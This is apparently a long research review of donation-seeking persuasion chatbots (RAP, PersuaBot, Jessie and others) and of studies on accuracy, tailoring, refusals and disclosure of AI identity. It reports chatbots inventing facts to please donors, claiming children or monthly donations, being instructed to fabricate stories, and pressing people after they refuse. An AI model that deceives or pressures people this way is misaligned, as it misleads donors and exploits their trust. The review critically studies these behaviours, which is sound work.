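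In one chat, a user remarked that many developing countries lack the systems to protect children. The social module generated a reply agreeing with the user and mentioning war zones. The agenda module then added an emotional appeal about growing up under the daily threat of violence. The appeal was next on the list regardless of what the user said, but the whole message read as a response to the remark.

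To test the design, 108 students from a course on language technology each chatted with either RAP or BART alone and rated it from 1 to 5 on eleven traits. RAP scored better on all eleven, but only the differences in competence (3.00 and 2.53) and confidence (3.72 and 3.35) were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for testing eleven traits. There is little sign that answering people persuaded them, since the scores for persuasiveness were almost the same (2.72 and 2.63) and nobody gave any money. It does seem to have kept them talking, as the clearest difference was that students wrote more to RAP, 5.75 words per turn compared with 3.70.

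The answers in RAP's factual module are whatever crowd workers typed when they played the persuader in the original conversations, and nothing in the system checks them, a weakness that the ratings don't reveal. The answers also go out of date. When a student brought up the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot produced nothing that passed its own safety filter, and the word Ukraine had never appeared in BART's training conversations. RAP answered that it also worried about children in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Libya, and then announced its own donation.

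### Checking a reply before sending it

PersuaBot, the system that Furumai and colleagues built, lets a language model write freely and then checks the result. An invented story still shows what kind of argument the model considered suitable at that point, so PersuaBot keeps the argument and replaces the invention:

1. The language model writes a reply.
2. It splits the reply into sections and labels each one with its purpose, such as "tell an impact story".
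3. The program breaks each section into separate claims, searches a collection of text from the charity's website, and has the model judge whether the text supports each claim.
4. If a section fails, the model writes a new search query based on its purpose. In Maria's case, the query asks for inspiring stories of children whom the charity has saved and does not mention Maria.
5. The model rewrites the whole reply with the facts it has found, including any that answer the persuadee's latest question. If the search finds nothing suitable, the program drops the section and notifies the developer.

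The new search found a story about Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, 16, who were injured by a landmine in Yemen while collecting firewood, and this story replaced Maria's.

Furumai and colleagues compared PersuaBot with three other chatbots: GPT-3.5 without checks, a version of RAP running on GPT-3.5, and a chatbot built for factual questions, which deletes claims it can't support but doesn't look for replacements. They recruited 160 crowd workers, 40 for each chatbot. The workers knew they were playing a role and that no money would change hands. They rated the chatbots from 1 to 5, and a high score for honesty meant that the chatbot did not pretend to be human. Other workers compared the chatbots' claims with the text from the website.

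| Chatbot | Persuasive | Honest | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 3.8 | 94.3% |
| Chatbot for factual questions | 3.1 | 4.0 | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.5 | 3.8 | 76.1% |
| RAP with GPT-3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 79.9% |

The chatbot that deleted claims was a weak persuader. One worker complained of having to get it to mention anything positive about Save the Children. PersuaBot did clearly better than that chatbot, but its 0.4-point lead over plain GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. With hard-to-persuade simulated donors, plain GPT-3.5 scored a little higher than PersuaBot (3.9 compared with 3.6). So checking probably doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive, but it made PersuaBot far more accurate with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

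The chatbots also invented more facts when donors were difficult. The share of GPT-3.5's claims that had support fell from 79% with cooperative simulated donors to 64% with difficult ones, and PersuaBot's fell from 100% to 91%. Furumai and colleagues think this happens because the chatbots look for facts that suit the person's interests. When one simulated donor cared about military history, GPT-3.5 first admitted that the charity had no programmes for war memorials. The donor misread this as a yes and asked for recent examples, and GPT-3.5 falsely replied that the charity had "recently launched a project to restore and preserve a war memorial". A likely cause, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), is that developers train models on human ratings and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

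A claim counted as unsupported in these percentages may still be true, because the charity's website doesn't contain everything. More importantly, the website belongs to the charity. When a worker worried that the charity might misuse donations, PersuaBot cited audited accounts and the charity's own figure that 85% of its spending went to programmes. That answer counts as fully supported, but a sceptical donor would want an outside source, which PersuaBot could provide only if its collection included independent reports.

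### Children and donations that a machine does not have

No website can confirm or refute a personal claim such as "I donate every month". When the chatbot Jessie asks for a donation in its sample chat, it says it wonders what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria", though it has no kids. The line is a retrieved message that a human persuader originally typed. That person may well have been a parent, in which case the line was honest when they wrote it and became misleading when the chatbot reused it.

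"Save the Children works in over 100 countries" is equally true whether a person or a chatbot writes it, but self-modeling and personal stories are claims about the writer's own life. A chatbot that perfectly imitates honest human persuaders will therefore make false claims about itself, and training it on more human conversations won't help.

An operator could make some of these statements true. For example, "I will match your donation" is honest if the operator provides the money. But no operator could make a chatbot's claim to have children true.

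RAP had the same problem. It told one student that it was going to donate a bit of its money, and the student replied, "You encourage me to get into the habit of donating as well." The students knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so a false example can apparently influence even people who could have worked out that it was false. RAP's agenda includes an attempt to fix the problem by changing who the story is about. In 2019, a human persuader wrote that "My brother and I" had replaced birthday gifts with donations. In RAP's example of a personal story, the chatbot says that someone told it about doing this with his brother. This version is also false, because nobody told the chatbot the story. The chatbot could truthfully have said that a participant in a 2019 study had done this.

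Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, estimated how common such statements are. They showed crowd workers about 100 persuader messages from PersuasionForGood, each with the message before it, and asked whether a machine could truthfully say them. The workers judged that a machine could truthfully say about 90% of them. If one message in ten is impossible for a machine and the messages are independent, about 65% of conversations with ten persuader messages will contain at least one impossible message. The true share of false claims may be higher, because the workers judged what some advanced machine could truthfully say. Such a machine might be able to donate, but the chatbot sending the message does not. The workers considered about a third of the replies by the study's two BlenderBot versions impossible for a machine, so RAP's small-talk module was probably another source of false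 personal claims.

The ratings in Furumai and colleagues' experiment suggest that invented facts and false personal claims are separate problems. GPT-3.5 on its own had the least support for its claims but scored as high for honesty as PersuaBot. RAP had slightly better support than GPT-3.5 but the lowest honesty score, presumably because its agenda included self-modeling and personal stories. In one simulated chat, when the donor asked only where to find the charity's financial reports, RAP added that it donated every month. A worker who noticed a similar claim thought the chatbot was trying to seem human. The same worker objected that RAP had written "as a parent" to someone without children, a false claim about the persuadee rather than the chatbot.

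A chatbot can also claim outright to be human. *Mirages* (2023) describes earlier tests in which research chatbots and commercial voice assistants mostly failed to answer truthfully when asked whether they were machines. PersuaBot did better when a worker asked whether they had hurt its feelings. It replied that it was an AI and had no feelings, then went back to talking about the charity.

The simplest remedy is to remove the two strategies, as GDP-Zero did, or to allow them only when the claims are true, as the 2026 donation prompt does. The chatbot can still tell stories. PersuaBot replaced Maria's story with one about Maha and Maya, which anyone can check and which can move people just as a story about the persuader's own family can.

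### More claims, accurate or not

Checking facts protects the persuadee but may not help the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues studied this in conversations about British policy questions, not donations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. An automated system extracted every checkable claim from the persuader's messages and searched the web to verify it. The researchers compared the average number of claims with the average change in opinion across 13 groups of conversations, whose persuaders ranged from random crowd workers to elite debaters and AI models.

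The number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasiveness between these groups, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If people could recognise and ignore false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With just 13 averages, one or two models could account for the gap, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

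People seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with only 33 participants. GPT-4o-mini moved people's opinions toward its side in 51% of debates when it combined invented statistics with personal details, compared with 32% for a fixed text written by a human.

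In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders made false statements more often than true but misleading ones, and that humans made false statements more often than language models did.

The AI's main advantage was volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a debater fewer than 300. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed some of the AI's messages by about 92 seconds and had it write about 55 words at a time. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters fell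 from 4.1 points on the 100-point scale to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. These debaters had received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

This shows that speed and length matter, but not that the number of claims is the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have achieved more with each claim or persuaded people in other ways. Besides reducing the number of claims, the constraint made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, although their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell the most.

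The humans in the comparison also couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply, a disadvantage they might not have at work. A fundraiser with a file of prepared answers could send facts much faster by pasting them, as the persuaders in PersuasionForGood did with text from the charity's website.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) offers a different explanation. In that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people towards both right and wrong quiz answers more effectively than paid human persuaders did, and an analysis of the wording suggested that the model expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own conversations and found no support for it. Their AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and controlling for these words did not reduce its lead.

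The number of claims a chatbot makes may matter less for donations, since information seems to change attitudes more than actions. But a charity that instructs its chatbot to give many facts also makes errors more likely. If a chatbot made 37 claims per conversation and 94.3% of them had support, the same share as PersuaBot's, each person would read about two unsupported claims and probably not notice them.

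## Adapting to the person and responding to refusal

A fundraiser who talks to one person at a time can change the appeal to suit that person. For a chatbot to do this well, it has to know something about the person it is talking to, and its designers have to know which appeals work on people like that. They need evidence that an appeal works better on one kind of person than on another, which statisticians call an interaction. If agreeable people give more often whatever the persuader writes, that helps a charity decide whom to approach, but it does not help the chatbot choose an appeal.

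### Who gave, and who responded to what

Everyone in PersuasionForGood filled in a long survey before the conversation, so Wang and colleagues could relate personality to giving across all 1,017 persuadees. Each extra point on the agreeableness scale went with nearly 80% higher odds of donating, and each extra point for concern about protecting others from harm went with about 46% higher odds. People who valued benevolence, described themselves as rational decision makers, or were older also gave more often, but these links were weaker. The age effect is small per year, but a 20-year difference in age went with roughly 50% higher odds.

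Wang and colleagues suggest that older people may give more because they have more money, or children of their own. But income had no link to giving in the same data, so the first explanation looks doubtful. The study tested 37 coefficients, of which about two would look significant by chance. Of the five significant results, only those for agreeableness and caring remain significant after correcting for this.

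Caring is also the only one of these traits that Shi and colleagues report as a predictor of giving to Jessie. Among participants who believed the identity in the chat window, men and people with medium incomes also gave more often, but neither sex nor income predicted giving in the 2019 study. Neither study had a control conversation, so generous people can't be distinguished from people who are easy to persuade.

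Wang and colleagues found that the appeals associated with more giving differed between kinds of people. Emotional appeals made no difference on average, but extroverts who received them tended to give more. Neurotic people tended to give more when asked about their own lives, while people who respect authority tended to give less. These results are weak, and they come from the 252 persuadees whose conversations were labeled by persuasion strategy.

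The published tables cover at least 120 combinations of a trait and a strategy without correcting for the number of tests, so about six would be significant by chance alone. For decision-making style, one of 20 combinations was significant, which is the number expected by chance. For the five personality traits, at least six of 50 were significant, more than the two or three expected, so some of these effects may be real, but nobody can tell which. One of the larger significant coefficients implies that asking agreeable people whether they have heard of the charity makes them much less likely to give, and it's hard to think of a reason for this.

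The sample is also far too small. If half of the 252 people were extroverts, and half of each group received an emotional appeal, there would be 63 people in each of four groups. The appeal would have to help extroverts about 25 percentage points more than introverts for the difference to be statistically significant. To have a good chance of detecting a more believable difference of 10 points, researchers would need around 3,100 people, three times the number in the whole collection.

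Finally, persuaders adapted to the replies, so an extrovert who was already about to give may have drawn more emotional appeals.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into these interactions, but they propose in their conclusion that more open people be asked whether they know the charity. They base this on a coefficient that their table does not mark as significant. A year later, five of the seven researchers helped build Jessie, which makes its appeals in the same order to everyone. Shi and colleagues justify the fixed order by writing that the 2019 study found no significant interaction between appeals and personalization. Their claim isn't quite what the 2019 paper reports, but it is a sensible reading of the evidence.

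Even a reliable interaction would be hard to use, because few donors will answer 62 questions before a chat. A chatbot can ask a few questions during the chat, though personal ones seem to help mainly when people believe they are talking to a human. Topic-specific information may be more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the persuadee changed the AI's lead over human persuaders in political conversations. Only what the person already thought about the issue and how much they knew about it clearly did.

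### Appeals written for a particular reader

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailoring with random assignment, using short written posts instead of conversations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read six posts on one page, each for a different cancer charity. Each participant could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

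GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set included one generic post, one addressed to the reader's own demographic group, and one addressed to a very different group. The groups combined age, gender, politics and religiosity, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might read a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. The researchers didn't tell readers who had written the posts or for whom.

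In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, but more than mismatched ones. In the second, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1%, and mismatched posts 11.0%. The bonus was 10 cents, so tailoring added about a quarter of a cent. The choice of writer made a similar difference. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised 14.2% of the bonus in the first experiment and 13.3% in the second, while posts by people raised 12.7% and 10.5%.

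Tailoring worked only in the second experiment, and Caffier and colleagues think this is because its human writers were better suited to the task. In the first experiment, 16 students with training in behavioural science wrote for groups they mostly didn't belong to. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves, with $10 for each of the ten most successful writers. But the researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, so better human writers should have increased the effect of tailoring only for the human posts. The effect did not differ significantly between the human and GPT-4.5 posts, so chance may explain the different results just as well.

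Tailoring looks less effective when judged by readers' ratings of persuasiveness, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored posts scored 4.93, its generic posts 4.94, and its mismatched posts only 4.55. The three versions of the human posts scored about the same. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailors its posts more obviously than people do, so readers outside the target group notice.

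Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use generic appeals if their data about donors is unreliable. The ratings support this, but the donations in the second experiment don't, since mismatched posts raised as much as generic ones. The mismatches were also extreme, whereas a chatbot that guesses someone's age, politics and religion will usually get some of them right.

The main limitation for a charity is that the six posts competed for the same 10 cents. The experiments show that a tailored post can attract a larger share of what people give, but not that tailoring makes people give more, which a chatbot raising money for one charity would have to do.

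### A gloomy chatbot that people trusted less

A designer can also vary the personality that the chatbot projects. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people from the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of Alex, a GPT-4o fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. The versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate, so nobody gave real money.

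People who talked to a pessimistic Alex tended to donate more, although the researchers had expected optimism to raise more. The result was borderline (p = .05), attitude accounted for only about 1% of the variation, and the eight versions did not differ significantly overall. Pessimism had a clearer effect on people's impressions. They trusted the pessimistic versions less, considered them less competent and felt worse after the conversation.

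This is odd, because people who trusted Alex more and thought it more competent generally donated more. Based on those links, the lower trust and perceived competence should have reduced donations to the pessimistic versions by about €0.55 per person. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given in order to feel better, which psychologists call negative-state relief. They warn that chatbots could exploit this through designs they call "affective dark patterns".

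Their own data fit this explanation poorly, since people in a better mood donated more, about €0.52 per point on the mood scale. But participants reported their mood after deciding on the donation, so donors may have felt better because they had given. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure mood between the conversation and the decision.

There are other reasons for caution. When participants divided €10 between their favourite charity and Alex's, one pessimistic version received the largest share and another received one of the smallest. The instructions also told every version to "fabricate realistic data/stories", so the experiment compares what the versions made up as much as how they spoke. Alex didn't always come across as intended, either. In a separate test with 193 people, 89% recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but fewer than a quarter of those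 who talked to an optimistic, submissive Alex saw it as submissive.

Genç and colleagues measured each style's average effect and did not match styles to people. Their result gives a charity little reason to make its chatbot gloomy, because a gloomy chatbot may bring a small gain in one conversation but definitely loses trust, and most charities want to ask the same people again.

### How people resist

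A chatbot can probably adapt better to what a person writes during the conversation than to their personality. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* found that the persuadee's tone and interest predicted giving much better than the persuader's strategies did. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) describes a donation chatbot that grades the persuadee's state and matches groups of strategies to it. The chatbot asks undecided or initially reluctant people about their concerns, gives sceptical people reasons to trust the charity, and gives willing people clear directions for donating.

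Such a system needs to recognise the different ways people resist persuasion. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, pointed out that researchers had mostly studied the persuader rather than the persuadee. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) give the fullest description in *RESPER*, where they labelled the persuadees' messages in 530 PersuasionForGood conversations with seven resisting strategies. In the table, a positive number in the last column means the strategy was associated with refusing to donate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

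| Strategy | Example | Share of persuadees' utterances | Link with refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% | 0.18* |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Counter-argument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% | −0.01 |
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% | 0.04 |
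| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.9% | 0.84* |

(Some labels are unkind. Someone who mentions their own children may just be describing their budget.)

Almost 82% of utterances showed no resistance, and many people agreed to donate without resisting. Among those who resisted, asking questions about the charity was more common than arguing. Dutt and colleagues count these questions as mild resistance, because a sceptical person asks them to check the charity's claims and can use the answers to refuse. For example, someone who learns that the money goes abroad can reply that they would rather help children at home.

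Many persuadees who ask such questions are just curious, but the result suggests that not every question is a sign of interest in donating. Someone who asks how to donate is probably close to giving, whereas someone who asks what share of the money reaches the children may be looking for a reason not to give.

Dutt and colleagues also used each side's strategies to predict whether the persuadee would refuse. The persuadee's resistance strategies predicted this slightly better than the persuader's strategies (a macro F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.59), and using both raised the score to 0.65. The small advantage is unsurprising, since a resistance message like "Not today" is already close to a refusal.

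Their classifier for the seven strategies reached a macro F1 of only 0.56, and its most common mistake was to miss resistance altogether. A chatbot using it would often continue without responding to the person's objection. Current language models presumably recognise a refusal much more reliably, so deciding how the chatbot should respond is now the harder problem.

### Replying to "no", "not now" and "I already give elsewhere"

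Shi and colleagues suspect that a classification error led to the complaint that the chatbot Jessie "wouldn't take my answer". But if that answer was no, classifying it correctly would not have helped, because Jessie's agenda has no rule for refusals. A person who turns down the first request can still get six more appeals, unless they take the option to leave after ten turns.

Other studies also keep people in the conversation after they have refused. The 2019 persuadees had to complete ten turns, and participants in the donation chat in *Train Yourself as an LLM* cannot finalise a decision before round seven. Outside a study, people who have had enough close the window, so data from these studies understate the drawbacks of persistence.

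A persuader can persist after an objection by answering it or by ignoring it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives a language model playing the persuadee instructions that can be used to tell these apart. A concern stays open until the persuader resolves it with sound reasoning, concrete evidence, or a change to the request that fits the person's situation. A vague promise to sort something out later doesn't count. If the persuader repeats itself or applies pressure "without new substance", the persuadee ends the conversation.

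Dutt and colleagues print an exchange that shows why the standard is useful. The persuadee asks whether a donation goes straight to the organisation, explaining that some organisations don't divide the money properly. The persuader replies that "some groups" have checked this one. The reply is on topic, but it names no group and gives no figure, so by this standard the concern is still open. The persuadee writes, "I will certainly consider it", which sounds more like a polite way to end the conversation than a change of mind. A link to an independent audit would have answered the concern, but even a moving story about a child in Syria would not have addressed it.

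What a good reply looks like depends on what the person has written.

A flat "no" contains no concern to resolve. The chatbot can accept it, thank the person and mention once where they can donate if they ever want to, rather than start a debate by asking for a reason.

Some people who refuse do give in the end, which is the case for continuing to ask. Based on the coefficient Dutt and colleagues report, one flat refusal would raise the chance of not giving from 46% to about 66%, so perhaps a third of the people who wrote one still donated. This estimate is rough, and these people had to keep talking. It also doesn't separate those who heard a better argument from those who gave a few cents to be left alone. A charity that wants donations only from people persuaded by a better argument has to stop at "no" and accept that it will lose some of them.

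**"Not now"** can be a real postponement or a polite refusal. Dutt and colleagues classify "Not today" as a flat refusal. If the person gives a reason, the chatbot can check whether it applies. For example, someone waiting for a cheque may not realise that the donation comes out of the payment for the task, so it helps to say so once. If the person gives no reason, the chatbot should treat the message as a no. It could offer a reminder, but should send one only if the person says yes.

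If a person says "I already give elsewhere," the chatbot has nothing to correct. It might add one relevant fact, such as what this charity does that the other doesn't, and ask whether the person would like to support both. It should not criticize the other charity or suggest moving the donation. If a person gives $1 to Save the Children instead of to an animal shelter, the chatbot's success rate goes up but the total given to charity stays the same.

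### When to stop

By the same standard, a persuader may reply to an objection if it has something new and relevant to say. It should stop after a flat refusal, when the person repeats an objection it has already answered, or when it can only rephrase its request. It should also stop when the obstacle is money, because no argument makes a donation more affordable. At most it can mention that a smaller amount is possible, and even that is pressure if the person has just said they can't afford to give.

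Petrova and colleagues' analysis of persuasion strategies in the 2019 conversations gives this rule some support. Persuadees' next messages were negative 27% of the time after an attempt to induce guilt, compared with about 7% after an offer of something in return. When persuadees sounded equally positive and interested, conversations with a direct call to action had about 30% lower odds of ending in a donation. Here too, the refusal may have come before the pressure. The effect of heavier pressure is also unclear from these conversations, because threats and false urgency made up only 0.2% of the persuaders' turns.

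An experiment could settle much of this. When a participant first refuses, the program would randomly end the conversation politely, answer the stated concern once, or continue with its planned appeals. Participants would need to be free to leave at any time with their full payment. The researchers should measure how much each group gives and how many people would agree to talk to the charity again.

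## Whether people think they are talking to a machine

Shi and colleagues built the chatbot Jessie mainly to find out whether people give less when they think a machine is asking. Earlier research suggested different answers. According to the "computers are social actors" theory, people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, so a machine should raise as much as a person. According to the uncanny valley theory, a machine that seems almost human makes people uneasy, so a chatbot that asks about someone's children might put them off.

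### The Jessie experiment

The researchers recruited 790 people on Mechanical Turk. Each could take part only once and earned $2 for about 15 minutes of surveys and chatting. About half, chosen at random, saw the name "Jessie" before each of the chatbot's messages, and the others saw "Jessie (bot)". The label appeared at least ten times per conversation, so it was hard to miss.

The researchers also randomly varied what Jessie asked before proposing a donation:

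- no questions
- two general questions, on whether the person had heard of Save the Children and had ever donated to a charity
- two personal questions, on whether the person knew about the dangers children face in areas of conflict and had kids
- all four questions

This produced eight groups of about 100 people. After the chat, participants rated their partner and said whether they thought it was a chatbot or a human. They then privately entered how much of the $2 they wanted to give.

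Overall, 45% of people in the 2020 chatbot study by Shi and colleagues gave something, compared with 54% of those asked by a human in the 2019 study. This is weak evidence that machines raise less money, because the two studies recruited people separately, the sum at stake was larger in 2020, and Shi and colleagues removed anyone who typed fewer than 50 words.

The "(bot)" label hardly changed what people believed. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". People relied on the conversation instead. One participant who saw the "(bot)" label thought the replies were too heartfelt for a machine, and another took a reminder to leave the chat as a sign that they were talking to a human. A participant who saw no label suspected a chatbot because the replies came so quickly.

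The label was not linked to giving, but people who thought they had a human partner had about 55% higher odds of donating (a coefficient of 0.44). With 45% giving overall, that corresponds to roughly 52% of the people who thought Jessie was human and 41% of the rest. The gap was clearest among people who were asked the personal questions, with or without the general ones. People who were asked no questions gave slightly more often than the others, so the personal questions may have discouraged those who recognised a machine more than they encouraged anyone else.

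### Why belief may not have caused the giving

Shi and colleagues assigned the label at random, but participants formed their own beliefs during the conversation. Someone who agreed to donate early got a few short, relevant messages about the amount and a goodbye. Someone who refused got up to six more appeals, which often didn't fit the conversation, so Jessie had more chances to look like a machine. This happened with the participant who identified a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer." In such cases, unwillingness to give led to the belief, so the belief can't explain the decision about donating.

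The wording of people's messages also fits this explanation. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot used words like "but" and "not" more often, while those who thought they were talking to a person used more positive emotional words. Shi and colleagues suggest that people feel a greater need to make distinctions when they talk to a machine, although people also use "but" and "not" to turn down requests.

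A second analysis seems to show that the label itself reduced donations. It included only the people who believed the label they saw, about half of the 790. Among them, the label "Jessie (bot)" was associated with about 40% lower odds of giving (a coefficient of −0.52).

This analysis loses the benefit of random assignment because it selects people by what they believed after they were assigned. Suppose a third of people always think they are talking to a human, whatever the label, and 52% of them give. The rest always recognise a machine, and 41% of them give. The label has no effect on anyone. If researchers keep only the people who believed the label, the "Jessie" group will contain only the first kind of person and the "Jessie (bot)" group only the second. The "(bot)" label will then appear to lower the donation rate by 11 percentage points, about as much as Shi and colleagues found.

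The researchers also report that people who saw "Jessie" but suspected a machine were the least likely to give, which they take as support for the uncanny valley theory. Their test asks whether disbelieving the label had a different effect for each label. Disbelieving "Jessie" means thinking it's a chatbot, while disbelieving "Jessie (bot)" means thinking it's a human. A significant result therefore only shows again that people who thought they had a human partner gave more often. To support the theory, they would have to compare two groups that both recognised a machine, one with the honest label and one without it.

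Random assignment does protect the comparison between everyone who saw "Jessie" and everyone who saw "Jessie (bot)". Shi and colleagues conclude that the displayed identity was not what affected donations. But with about 395 people per label, they could easily have missed a difference of six or seven points. The comparison also can't show how people's beliefs about whether they were talking to a bot affect donations if the labels didn't change those beliefs.

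People who recognised Jessie as a machine were more likely to donate the more competent they found it, with about 70% higher odds for each step on a five-point scale. People who saw the "(bot)" label rated the conversation as slightly more natural than the others did, probably because they expected less of a chatbot.

### A name, a story and the word "I"

A chatbot can seem more or less human for reasons other than its label. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), 76 people talked to a chatbot that represented a charity and used either emotional or logical appeals. A researcher typed the replies, so the chatbot didn't make the kind of mistakes that showed people Jessie was a machine. For some of the participants, the chatbot had humanlike features such as a name and a narrative. These features made it seem more human but didn't make people more willing to donate, and they worsened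 people's attitude towards it.

The experiment could hardly have found an increase, because 81.6% of participants gave the full $10. It also had only about 38 people per version, so it could have detected only a very large difference. The worse attitudes are still a reason not to give a charity's chatbot a life story just to make it likeable.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) tested whether a story works better in the first person ("I lost my home in the flood") or the third ("She lost her home in the flood"). The researchers told every participant whether the fundraiser was an AI or a human. In the first of three experiments, described in Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, 345 participants read about a girl with a serious illness. Each could keep or donate 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money. The table shows the average donation in tokens.

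| Fundraiser | First person | Third person | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 | 62.5 |

The AI did better with "I" and the human did better with "she", the opposite of what Thomas Talhelm, one of the researchers, had predicted. In a second experiment, with 355 people and an appeal about a student who had lost her parents, how much sympathy people felt accounted for the pattern, but how credible they found the fundraiser did not. In a third, with 663 people and a disaster appeal, the pattern disappeared when the story was about an anonymous group.

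Talhelm suggests that a first-person story makes people feel close to one individual, while the AI avoids the suspicion people feel when a human asks for money. Participants did rate the human fundraisers as more manipulative, even when the appeal was the same. But the effects are surprisingly large: changing the narrator moved donations by about 25 tokens in each direction, roughly one standard deviation, whereas most wording changes in fundraising shift donations by a few percent. A charity shouldn't count on an effect close to that size until another team repeats these experiments.

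A chatbot that tells the story in the first person also makes a false claim about itself, because it has never lost a home in a flood. It could avoid this by openly quoting a real person, but that might not work as well as a story that leaves unclear whether the narrator is the fundraiser.

The averages in the last column show that the openly artificial fundraiser raised about five tokens less than the human one, a difference just large enough to be unlikely to be due to chance. With its better style of story, the AI reached 69.8, close to the human's best result of 74.7. Chicago Booth adds that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse than openly artificial ones.

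### Does disclosure cost donations?

Experiments with written appeals suggest that knowing AI was involved often affects how much people give. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters written by AI or by people, including some written by one and edited by the other. When readers didn't know where the letters came from, all the versions increased donations by similar amounts. When the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, the increase disappeared, even if AI had only edited a person's letter.

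This result is bad for charities that use AI as an editor. The letters worked equally well when the use of AI was not disclosed, so readers were reacting to the disclosure rather than to bad writing.

*1 Fundraising finding*, published by MarketSmart, a company that serves fundraisers, describes a series of experiments by Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) with similar results. On Facebook, labelling the image in a charity's appeal as AI-generated reduced clicks by about 25%. In later experiments, people were less inclined to donate when they learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal or plan its fundraising. They found the charity less sincere and thought it cared more about financial targets than about helping.

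When the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children", the penalty disappeared. In one experiment, people could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag, and the money went to a children's charity. Disclosing the use of AI in the campaign reduced payments when the charity offered the bag, but not when a company did. Most of these outcomes are clicks or intentions, so the size of the loss in actual donations is uncertain. Facebook decides which users see each advertisement, so the two audiences in the first experiment may have differed.

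Disclosure seems to matter less for political arguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points. It made no difference whether a message was labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, although most people believed the label.

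A likely reason for the contrast is that people can judge a policy argument without caring who wrote it, while a donation is partly a response to the person asking, and donors want to look generous to that person. People who thought Jessie was human kept their promises less consistently, which fits this explanation.

Economic games also offer some support for it. In a dictator game, one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that people gave away 8% more in this game after advice from a human than after advice from an AI, but the human advice also differed in content. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair and less trusting when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. This effect may be weaker in a donation chat, because the money goes to children whoever is asking.

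It is not yet known how much donations fall, if at all, when a chatbot asking for them discloses that it is a machine. In the study where Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. They also didn't ask participants which they thought it was, because many people in their other experiments had several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. Caffier and colleagues likewise found that AI-written posts raised slightly more than human-written ones among readers who didn't know who had written them. A charity that is open about using a chatbot therefore can't assume it would raise as much as the AI did in these studies.

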